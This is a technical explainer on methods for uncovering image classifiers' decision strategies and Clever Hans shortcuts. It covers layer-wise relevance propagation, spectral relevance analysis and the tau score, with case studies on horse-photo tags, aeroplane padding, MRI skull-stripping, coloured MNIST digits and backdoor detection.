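# Methods for finding the decision strategies of image classifiers, and how they compare

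## What a decision strategy is and how attribution maps are computed

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reacting to slight, unconscious movements of the people around him, as Schmidjell, Range and colleagues (2012) recount in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Image classifiers can also get the right answer from an irrelevant cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a classifier that recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

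An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to assign pictures to a fixed set of classes. Nobody writes down its rules, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. They have five main methods. They can compute which pixels contributed to each answer and group the resulting maps, or group the network's internal features instead. They can search by optimisation for the part of an image that decides the answer, or look for every part that would be enough by itself to produce it. Or they can alter the image and see whether the answer changes.

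### Why test accuracy is not enough

A classifier takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and computes a class score $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The softmax function usually turns these scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The classifier labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Test accuracy is the share of images kept out of training that it labels correctly.

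Suppose one classifier relies on the outline of the horse and another on the tag, and every horse photograph in the test set has a tag while no other photograph does. Both classifiers label every image correctly, so no statistic based on those labels can distinguish them. Correlations in real collections are less exact, but developers often make the test set by setting aside a random part of the same collection. The test images then contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Accuracy stays high during development and can drop sharply when the classifier is applied to images from another source.

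In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUROC of 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat.) Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class scored 0.89 on the same test images, so an ordinary comparison would have favoured the networks that used the watermark. When the watermark was equally common in both classes of test images, the networks that used it fell to 0.79, while the others stayed at 0.89. But to see that drop, someone has to suspect the watermark already and build a test set without the correlation.

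In that experiment the shortcut helped on the test set, but a shortcut doesn't have to. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that one training procedure can produce many models that perform equally well on test data but behave very differently in use, and that something as arbitrary as the random seed can determine which one results. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), researchers deliberately trained several models to respond to different features, and obtained three that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different visual clues.

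In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) use the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where equally accurate models give the same image the same label based on different evidence. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data or which units were randomly switched off during training, and found that models with similar accuracy may rely on different features. They measured evidence with attribution maps, which they do not treat as a causal account of what happens inside the network.

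### Three meanings of "decision strategy"

A decision strategy is a kind of evidence, such as an object part, a background or a watermark, that a classifier relies on for a class across many images. One class can have several strategies. A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Typically, an unrecorded factor produces both the feature and the label. For example, if a photographer mostly takes pictures of dogs and signs every picture, the signature becomes a predictor of "dog". A Clever Hans strategy is a decision strategy that gets right answers on the available data by using a feature unrelated to the intended task.

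Whether a strategy deserves that name is a human judgement about the task. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the classifier with the horse tags also recognised ships mostly by the water in the lower half of the picture. Water does usually appear with ships, so a user who only sorts holiday photographs may not mind this strategy, but a user who needs to find ships in dry dock will.

Researchers use "decision strategy" to mean three things. Some mean a pattern of evidence that recurs across images, and look for it in a large collection of heatmaps. Others mean a sufficient region, a part of one image that keeps the classifier's decision when everything else is hidden. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add that the region must be minimal, so that no smaller part of it is sufficient. Still others mean a feature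 whose alteration changes the decision. A region meets this definition, and is called necessary, if hiding only that region changes the label.

A sufficient region, a necessary region and a recurring pattern are not always the same. Suppose a classifier answers "horse" whenever it finds a tag in at least one of two corners, and a photograph has a tag in both. Each tag is a sufficient region, but neither is necessary, because hiding one leaves the other in place. If only three photographs in a collection of thousands have tags, a search for recurring patterns may well miss the tag, even though it determines the answer in all three.

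Something similar happens in real networks. When Kelly and Chockler searched for sufficient regions in three of them, the regions averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of the image. Regions that were both sufficient and necessary, and that also reproduced the network's original confidence, took up about 53%. The network labelled one picture of a wash basin with a confidence of 0.6, but gave the sufficient region the same label with a confidence of only 0.04. A confidence that low can still be the highest when the rest of the probability is spread over many other classes, but it matches the original decision only weakly.

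A region that is sufficient for a label can stop being sufficient when more of the image is restored. In a photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug". Restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the label to a young newt, and restoring the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug".

### How attribution maps are computed

An attribution map assigns each pixel or region a score for how much it contributed to one output. A heatmap is an attribution map drawn in colour over the image.

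For a linear model, the scores can be read directly from the formula for the class score, $f_c(x) = \sum_i w_{ic}x_i + b_c$, where the $w_{ic}$ are learned weights and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. Input $i$ contributes exactly $w_{ic}x_i$. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as an extension of this idea to deep networks, where a pixel affects the output only through many intermediate neurons.

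Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts from the class score, before the softmax, and treats it as a quantity of "relevance" to distribute. Going backwards layer by layer, it divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs, in proportion to what each of them put in:

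$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $j$ runs over the neurons that neuron $i$ feeds into, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of $i$ to $j$, usually the activation of $i$ times the weight between them. The fraction is $i$'s share of the relevance of $j$. The shares of all the inputs to one neuron add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. At the pixels this gives the conservation property:

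$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Suppose an output neuron has two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, with weights 3 and −2 and no bias. Multiplying each input by its weight gives contributions of 6 and −2. The neuron outputs their sum, or zero if the sum is negative, so here it outputs 4. LRP divides this output between the inputs in proportion to their contributions, giving the first $\frac{6}{4} \times 4 = 6$ and the second $\frac{-2}{4} \times 4 = -2$, which add up to 4. The positive score means the first input is evidence for the class, and the negative score means the second is evidence against it.

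Adding a bias of 1 raises the output to 5, and the formula above then assigns 7.5 and −2.5 to the inputs. Bach and colleagues also describe a version that includes the bias in the denominator. In that version the inputs keep their scores of 6 and −2, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias.

A more serious problem arises when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 6 and −5.9, the denominator is 0.1, and a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes down 60 and −59. The ε-rule reduces this problem by adding a small constant to the magnitude of the denominator, but some relevance is lost. The αβ-rule instead distributes relevance over positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores the negative ones, and the neuron in the example then gives its inputs 4 and 0, so the map no longer shows the evidence against the class. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints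 that several algorithms can satisfy, so an image's LRP heatmap depends on the rule used.

Other methods ask different questions of the same network:

- A gradient map records how fast the class score would change with a small change in each pixel. It describes the sensitivity of the score at that image, whereas LRP divides up the score itself.
- Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer of the network. It weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it and adds them up, which gives a coarse heatmap of regions.
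- Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls.

The one-neuron example shows how much the choice matters. The occlusion row replaces an input with zero.

| Method | Score for input 1 | Score for input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | 6 | −2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient | 3 | −2 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −2 |

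All four rows are correct answers to their own questions.

### What a high score does and doesn't establish

Changing an input with a high attribution score does not always change the decision, even in a tiny model. Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$, capped at 1, and both inputs equal 1. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, gives each input a score of ½ if the baseline is zero. But setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1.

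*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average on a baseline. It is linear if, in a model that simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only such scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a given feature. LRP's conservation property resembles completeness but isn't enough to bring LRP under the theorem. The theorem is about the worst case over all models in the class, so the scores might be more reliable for trained networks, though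 the paper also reports failures on standard datasets. It recommends querying the model directly, many times.

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues raises a more practical worry that does apply to LRP. They tested five attribution methods, two of them variants of LRP, and measured how much importance fell on the watermarked area relative to the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when a test image had the watermark and around 1 when it didn't, whether the network had learned to use the watermark, had seen it equally often on cats and dogs, or had never seen it in training. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or evenly spread in training explained 2% or 3%. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps.

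There are reasons not to abandon attribution maps over this result. Clark and colleagues used one type of network with default settings, and they took absolute values, which merges evidence for a class with evidence against it. The sign can matter a good deal. In a smile classifier that Delzer and Bender show, a bold watermark counted towards "smiling" and against "not smiling", which a map without signs would hide. A network trained on evenly spread watermarks may also have a good reason to process them, since it has to recognise the animal underneath, but this can't explain the result for networks trained without watermarks. A bright patch on a tag is a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag, and testing this requires changing the tag.

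### From one image to a whole dataset

Each of these maps explains one decision about one image. Because a decision strategy applies across many images, a few sensible heatmaps don't rule out a bad strategy. Delzer and Bender point out that a classifier that relies on a confounder can produce reasonable explanations for images that don't contain it.

Inspecting heatmaps one by one quickly becomes unmanageable. If a confounder appears in 1% of the images of a class, a person who looks at 50 randomly chosen heatmaps has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 heatmaps per class, or 300,000 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The person also has to recognise the problem when it appears. A heatmap shows only location, so a bright patch on an animal's flank could be due to its colour, texture or outline. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who inspected many heatmaps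 themselves, call the work laborious and costly.

Averaging the attribution maps of a class does not reveal the classifier's decision strategies. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the important part of a ship is the wheelhouse in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others. The average of those maps is a bright area in the middle of the frame.

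## Clustering attribution maps with spectral relevance analysis

One way around this problem is to group similar maps first. A person can then look at a few maps from each group, and an unusual pattern can form a group of its own. Lapuschkin and colleagues built a procedure that does this, called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. They call it semi-automated because a program forms the groups, but a person has to work out what the maps in a group have in common and whether the classifier should use it.

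### The algorithm

SpRAy usually runs on one class at a time, starting from an LRP map of the class score for every image of that class. The maps must all be the same size because the clustering compares them position by position. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each map into a 20 × 20 grid and summed the relevance in each cell, which reduced every map to 400 numbers. Smaller maps make the clustering faster and more robust, although positive and negative relevance in the same cell can cancel out.

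The program then builds a graph that links each map to the maps most like it. A matrix $S$ records the links, with $s_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked up the $k$ nearest neighbours of each map, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ maps, or about 6 neighbours for 300 maps. They set $s_{ij}$ to 1 if either map was among the other's nearest neighbours and to 0 if not. Delzer and Bender describe a version with graded links between neighbours:

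$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is map $i$ written as a list of numbers, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Adding up row $i$ of $S$ gives the total strength of map $i$'s links. These totals form the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and the normalised graph Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To see what $L$ does, give every map a number. Multiplying the list of numbers by $L$ subtracts from each map's number the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that this operation merely rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is close to zero, each map's number is almost equal to the average of its neighbours' numbers. The numbers therefore barely change within a tightly linked group and can differ only between groups with weak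 links or none.

A list with the same number for every map always has the eigenvalue 0. If the graph consists of several disconnected pieces, there is one zero eigenvalue for each piece. Real maps rarely separate so cleanly, so the user looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a symmetric form of the Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2}$, which has the same eigenvalues.)

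The eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues also give each map new coordinates. If the program keeps four of these eigenvectors, each map becomes a point with four coordinates instead of 400, and maps from the same group lie close together. A clustering algorithm such as k-means can then assign the points to clusters. The user inspects examples from each cluster, often using t-SNE, a method that plots the points in two dimensions and keeps similar ones close together.

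### An example with four maps

Suppose maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do maps 3 and 4, and the similarity between the two pairs is only 0.05:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 1 & 0 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0 & 1 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row adds up to 1.1, so $D^{-1}S$ is just $S$ divided by 1.1. The Laplacian then has these eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

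| Numbers for maps 1, 2, 3, 4 | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 − 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.18 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1 + 1/1.1 ≈ 1.91 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1 + 1/1.1 ≈ 1.91 |

The gaps between successive eigenvalues are 0.18, 1.73 and 0. The large gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. With the first two eigenvectors as coordinates, maps 1 and 2 are at (1, 1) and maps 3 and 4 are at (1, −1), so any clustering algorithm will separate the two pairs.

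If the similarity between the pairs rises to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. The largest gap now comes after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. This change happens at a similarity of one third. The second eigenvector still separates the two pairs perfectly, but a user who goes by the largest gap would not look at it.

### Four clusters of horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was the Fisher vector classifier that relied on the source tag. This older type of system collects small edge patterns from the whole picture and from seven smaller areas of it, summarises each area separately, and passes the summaries to a linear model. The two classifiers were almost equally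 good at recognising horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of a class above all others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues of the horse maps had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. The clustering produced four groups, which the researchers interpreted as four strategies:

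- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the source tag in portrait-format pictures
- detecting the source tag in landscape-format pictures
- detecting hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions

Only three kinds of evidence are involved here, since the tag accounts for two of the clusters.

Clustering the photographs instead of the maps would not have revealed this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tried it, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, as expected for a single cluster, and photographs with similar scenes and colours lay near each other. A tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a heatmap, which leaves out whatever the classifier ignored. The photographs are also the same for every classifier, so clustering them could not distinguish the Fisher vector classifier from the network.

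About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, all of them from one online collection of horse photographs. The researchers edited individual pictures to check that the tag mattered. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer barely changed. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". A comparison across the test set supported these results. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in pictures without it, while the network found about the same share in both.

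The same comparison was misleading for hurdles, because both classifiers did better on pictures with hurdles but only the Fisher vector classifier had relevance on the hurdles themselves. The network's heatmaps had their relevance on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographers tend to take these pictures from the front, in mid-jump, so the horse is clearly visible, which is probably why the network did well on them.

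The network's maps of the same photographs formed one cloud with no tag cluster. This suggests that the Fisher vector classifier's clusters of maps with a bright tag don't just reflect which photographs have one, a possibility raised by the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues. Together with the edited pictures, this is good evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag. It is weaker evidence that SpRAy can discover something new, because the researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual heatmaps.

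### Aeroplanes and padding

For most classes, the second eigenvalue was well above zero and the next ones were roughly evenly spaced, which suggests a single cluster. But the neural network's maps for the aeroplane class had large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues. In one small cluster of these maps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image.

The cause was how the researchers had prepared the pictures. The network accepts only square images, so they had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the empty strips by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in the air, this usually adds smooth blue bands. The network had learned to treat the bands as evidence for "aeroplane", and the researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

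Clustering the photographs would again have been misleading, because they separated by scenery, into aeroplanes against a clear sky and aeroplanes on the ground at airports. Clustering the heatmaps set some of the sky pictures apart because of their borders.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the suspicion by making the aeroplane pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the picture at its edges, cropping it, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. All five lowered the average score for "aeroplane", and noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than a random plain colour or cropping did. One would expect this order if the network looked for smooth, sky-coloured borders.

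They also ran the test on about 4,700 pictures without the "aeroplane" label. Sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score more at the top and bottom than at the sides, which matches the heatmaps. The padding was probably a supporting cue rather than the main one, since on average most of the relevance for this class still fell on the aeroplanes.

For aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier responded to plain background in the upper part of the picture, especially the top left, and counted anything that interrupted this background, including parts of the aeroplane, as evidence against an aeroplane. This pattern was easier to see in the t-SNE plot than in the eigenvalues, so someone who inspected only the classes with striking gaps between eigenvalues might have missed it.

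### Ranking the classes of ImageNet

A person can compare the eigenvalue plots of 20 classes by eye, but the standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extends SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes, so that a person can start with the most suspicious.

Anders and colleagues drew their plots from the spectral embedding $\Phi$, a table of the new coordinates that the eigenvectors provide, with one row for each map, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues had used the similarity graph. The clustering algorithm also uses $\Phi$, so the groups visible in Anders and colleagues' plots correspond closely to the clusters.

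Their score, $\tau$, measures how well separated the clusters in $\Phi$ are. It comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, a statistical method that compares the spread within groups to the distance between them. For a clustering $C^K$ with $K$ clusters $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the two quantities are

$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

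where $x_i$ is the row of $\Phi$ for map $i$, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ is the mean of all the maps. The method searches for the directions in which $S^{(b)}$, the scatter between clusters, is largest relative to $S^{(w)}$, the scatter within them. The value it reaches, after normalisation, is the separability $R(C^K)$.

With a single coordinate, the comparison is the scatter between clusters divided by the scatter within them. Suppose one cluster has points at 0 and 0.2 and another has points at 1 and 1.2. The scatter between them is 0.5 and the scatter within them is 0.04, so the ratio is 12.5. If the first cluster's points were at 0 and 0.8 and the second's were at 1 and 1.8, the cluster means would be just as far apart, but the ratio would drop to about 0.8.

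Because the right number of clusters is unknown, Anders and colleagues calculated the separability for a whole set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings and took the average:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C^K \in \mathbb{K}} R(C^K)$$

They applied this to VGG16, a widely used image network. In one analysis, they varied the number of clusters from 2 to 32. To find which cluster was responsible for a high $\tau$, they left out one cluster at a time and recalculated $\tau$. The cluster whose removal lowered it most was the first to inspect.

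The highly separated clusters included garbage trucks with the same watermark and mountain bikes with a grey border and a watermark. Pictures of cartons had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin one also appeared in other classes. In the class "stole" (a garment worn over the shoulders), one cluster consisted of shop mannequins, with high relevance on their heads.

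The class "laptop" stood out in the ranking because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures, which showed the same laptop lid from the same angle on a white background, with different designs printed on the lid. Anders and colleagues considered this a likely Clever Hans artefact. But a lid is part of a laptop, so one could also call it a legitimate feature that is badly overrepresented in the data.

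A high $\tau$ therefore indicates that some maps differ sharply from the rest, but a person still has to decide whether a confounder is the reason. A low $\tau$ doesn't rule out a confounder, since Anders and colleagues also found suspicious artefacts among the 20 lowest-ranked classes.

### Why one strategy can form several clusters

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it cannot match the same object in different places. If a map has a total relevance of 1, all in one of its 400 cells, moving that relevance to any other cell produces a map at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, from the original, however far apart the two cells are. Spreading the same relevance evenly over all 400 cells produces a map only about 1.00 away. By this measure, a map that highlights a dog's head on the left is closer to a uniform map than to one that highlights the head on the right.

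If the heads in a dataset are usually on either the left or the right, a single strategy, looking at heads, can produce two clusters. If the heads can be anywhere, the maps may overlap just enough to form a chain, producing one large cloud that doesn't show what the classifier uses. The easiest strategy to find is relying on a watermark that is always in the same corner.

Even the source tag's position varied slightly between pictures. A tag 120 pixels wide covers 5 of the grid's 20 columns in a picture 480 pixels wide, but almost 7 in a picture 360 pixels wide. This is probably why the portrait and landscape pictures formed separate clusters. The opposite error is also possible, because two different features in the same place can produce nearly identical maps and end up in one cluster.

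### Settings that change the result

A coarser grid makes SpRAy less sensitive to position, because nearby objects fall into the same cell, but it also blends small features into their surroundings. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported similar results on PASCAL VOC with grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50. This suggests that grid size matters little for detecting tags and borders, which lie at the edge of the picture, but it is weaker evidence for small objects in the middle of a cluttered scene.

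LRP scores the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately, and people usually add the three scores together before drawing a heatmap. If the confounder is a colour, adding the scores can discard the information that would have separated the maps. Anders and colleagues kept the channels separate when they tested SpRAy on coloured digits.

The number of neighbours limits how small a cluster can be. For a class with 1,000 images, $\log n$ gives about 7 neighbours. If a strategy occurs in only 5 images, each of their maps can have at most 4 neighbours from the same group. The other 3 come from outside it and link the small group to the main group of maps. Using fewer neighbours would help, but it would also break up large groups that belong together. Lapuschkin and colleagues found only small differences in the eigenvalues when they replaced the zeros and ones that represent links with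 distances between neighbouring maps.

The user often has to judge how many clusters to use. For the horse images, for example, there were gaps after both the third and fourth eigenvalues. Some clustering algorithms, such as DBSCAN, don't need the number in advance, but they require other settings. The user can also choose the layer at which LRP stops. Deeper layers may separate features that overlap in the picture, but their maps are hard for a person to read.

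Delzer and Bender faced many of these choices when they used SpRAy to identify images containing a confounder. They tried different layers, different numbers of eigenvectors, raw, averaged and shrunken attribution scores, and four clustering algorithms, and they examined the plots by hand. For some datasets they reached acceptable clusters only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know about the confounder would have reached the same result. With enough settings to try, a person can keep tuning until the clusters match a known answer, but someone looking for an unknown strategy can't tell when to stop.

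### Brain scans without skulls

Position is much less of a problem in brain imaging, because software can align every scan to a standard brain. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used SpRAy as part of a larger study of such scans. Skull-stripping is a routine step in which a program deletes everything outside the brain, leaving a sharp edge between brain tissue and black background. The researchers suspected that networks learn from this edge and overlook more specific signs of disease, such as changes in the contrast between grey and white matter.

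The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large public research collection, supplied 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. All scans of one person went into the same part of the data, so a network could not score well in the test by recognising individuals.

The researchers then prepared eight versions of the dataset. Four showed the whole head and four only the stripped brain. In each set, one version kept the original shades of grey. The other three were black and white, with every point brighter than a threshold turned white and the rest black. This removed the contrast between grey and white matter but kept shapes. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. For each version, the researchers trained a small network 30 times, using ten divisions of the data and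 three sets of starting weights. They also tested the networks on scans from their own Austrian studies, 401 from healthy people and 358 from patients. The table gives the average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Version of the scans | ADNI, whole head | ADNI, stripped | Austrian, whole head | Austrian, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
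| Black and white, 27.5% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On the ADNI scans, stripping the skull raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.82, and converting the stripped brains to black and white reduced performance very little. Tinauer and colleagues compared the greyscale stripped version with each of the others, run by run, on accuracy and on the error rates for patients and healthy people. Of 600 comparisons, 120 showed a significant difference, but only 13 of those involved black-and-white stripped brains. Each test set had only about 300 scans, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

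These results show that shape is enough to reach this level of performance, but not that a network relies on shape when it also has the shades of grey, because each version had its own network. The heatmaps provide evidence on this. For the network trained on grey, stripped brains, most of the relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. Its heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.51 to 0.58 with those of the networks trained on black-and-white stripped brains, but only 0.13 with those of the network trained on grey whole heads. Averaging heatmaps makes sense here, unlike with ships, because the same part of the brain is always in the same place.

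To apply SpRAy, Tinauer and colleagues reduced the heatmaps to 2-millimetre resolution, clustered them, examined the eigengaps and averaged the maps in each cluster. They presented three of the eight networks in detail, and only the one trained on whole heads at the 41.25% threshold had clusters that matched the split between patients and healthy people. One of its clusters had relevance in the left insular cortex, a region deep in the side of the brain. A similar cluster also had relevance in the skull, which the researchers had not expected to matter for Alzheimer's disease.

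They also clustered the heatmaps of misclassified scans. For the network trained on grey, stripped brains, the heatmaps of healthy people wrongly labelled as patients formed two groups. One group had relevance in the temporal lobe, and the other had more relevance around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. An average over all the scans would have hidden these possible explanations for the errors, but the researchers did not test them by altering the scans. The evidence for the main finding, the reliance on the brain's outline, came from the black-and-white images and the averaged heatmaps.

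It is debatable whether that reliance is a Clever Hans strategy. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume as a marker, so the outline contains real medical information. Tinauer and colleagues object that the network gets this information from an edge the software drew, and that the result can depend on how the software behaves.

The Austrian scans lend some support to this. The advantage of skull-stripping almost vanished there, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared to 0.72 for whole heads. The ADNI and Austrian images had similar numbers of points for whole heads, but the numbers differed systematically after stripping, even though both sets were prepared the same way. A network that had learned what size of brain to expect from the ADNI scans would make mistakes on the Austrian ones. However, skull-stripping can't be the only reason for the decline, because the networks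 trained on black-and-white whole heads at the two lower thresholds also fell to 0.53.

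## How often clustering finds a strategy known to be there

Nobody knows for certain which features the brain-scan networks relied on, so a study like that cannot show how often SpRAy overlooks a strategy. Measuring this requires classifiers whose strategies are known. Researchers make them by planting a confounder, such as a colour or a watermark, in some of the training images of one class and training a network on the result. They check that the network relies on the planted feature, usually by measuring its accuracy on images where the feature no longer indicates the class. They then cluster the attribution maps and see whether images with the feature separate from images without it.

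Researchers need to check whether the network uses the feature they planted. If it doesn't, a single cluster is the right result, and a separate cluster for that feature would be a false alarm.

### Coloured digits

MNIST is a collection of white handwritten digits on a black background. Anders and colleagues made ten versions of it, one for each digit. In each version, they gave about 20% of the images of that digit a distinctive colour and left the digits in all other images white. They then trained a small network on each version, so that one network could learn that blue means 0 and another that orange means 5.

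The colour appeared in only about 2% of the training images and improved accuracy by only about 0.02 percentage points on test images with the same share of colour. To find out which networks had learned to use it anyway, Anders and colleagues coloured every image in a validation set. A network that ignored colour would still get 98% to 99% of these digits right, while one that used only colour would give every image the same label and get about 10% right.

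They linked each map to its 4 nearest neighbours, kept two eigenvectors, split the maps into two clusters and calculated the separability score $\tau$. The score was high for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9. The networks for these five digits each got less than 30% of the coloured images right and tended to label them as the planted digit. For 2 and 4, the score was low, and the networks had barely learned the colour, if at all.

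Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment raised the worry that attribution maps reflect what is in the image whether or not the network uses it. These seven results bear on that worry. The coloured 2s and 4s looked as different from the white 2s and 4s as the coloured 0s did from the white 0s, but the maps of the 2s and 4s did not separate by colour. The clusters in this experiment therefore depended mostly on the network.

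One of the two exceptions was the network for the digit 8. It labelled many coloured digits as 8s, but its score was close to zero, so clustering missed a strategy that the network did use. Anders and colleagues do not explain why. The maps of the 8s may have differed more in some other respect, such as handwriting style, and with only two eigenvectors, the clustering could hardly capture more than one such difference.

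The network for the digit 1 had a high score even though it still classified more than half of the coloured images correctly. The score could be a false alarm, or the network could count colour as extra evidence for a 1 and still recognise a coloured 7 as a 7. Colouring the whole validation set can't distinguish between these explanations, because it only shows whether colour can override the shape of another digit.

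The test was also easy, because the colour was the same in every affected image, it appeared in a fifth of the class, and the researchers knew there were two groups to look for.

### Why backdoors are easier to find

Clustering attribution maps takes a lot of computation and judgement, and a simpler method from computer security might be enough. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to training images of many classes and changes all their labels to one target class. The trained network then gives the target label to any image with the pattern.

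Spectral Signature, a method by Brandon Tran and colleagues, looks for such images in the network's activations. For each image $x_i$ with a given label, it takes the list of activations $a(x_i)$ from inside the network and subtracts the average $\bar{a}$ for that label. It then finds the direction $v$ along which the activations vary most and gives each image an outlier score:

$$o_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar{a}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

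Anders and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They planted the same patch of 3 × 3 pixels in two ways. For the backdoor, they put it on 10% of all images and relabelled them "airplane". For the Clever Hans version, they put it on 25% of the airplane images and left the labels unchanged. The outlier scores identified the backdoor images perfectly (AUROC 1.0) but were no better than guessing for the Clever Hans images (AUROC about 0.5).

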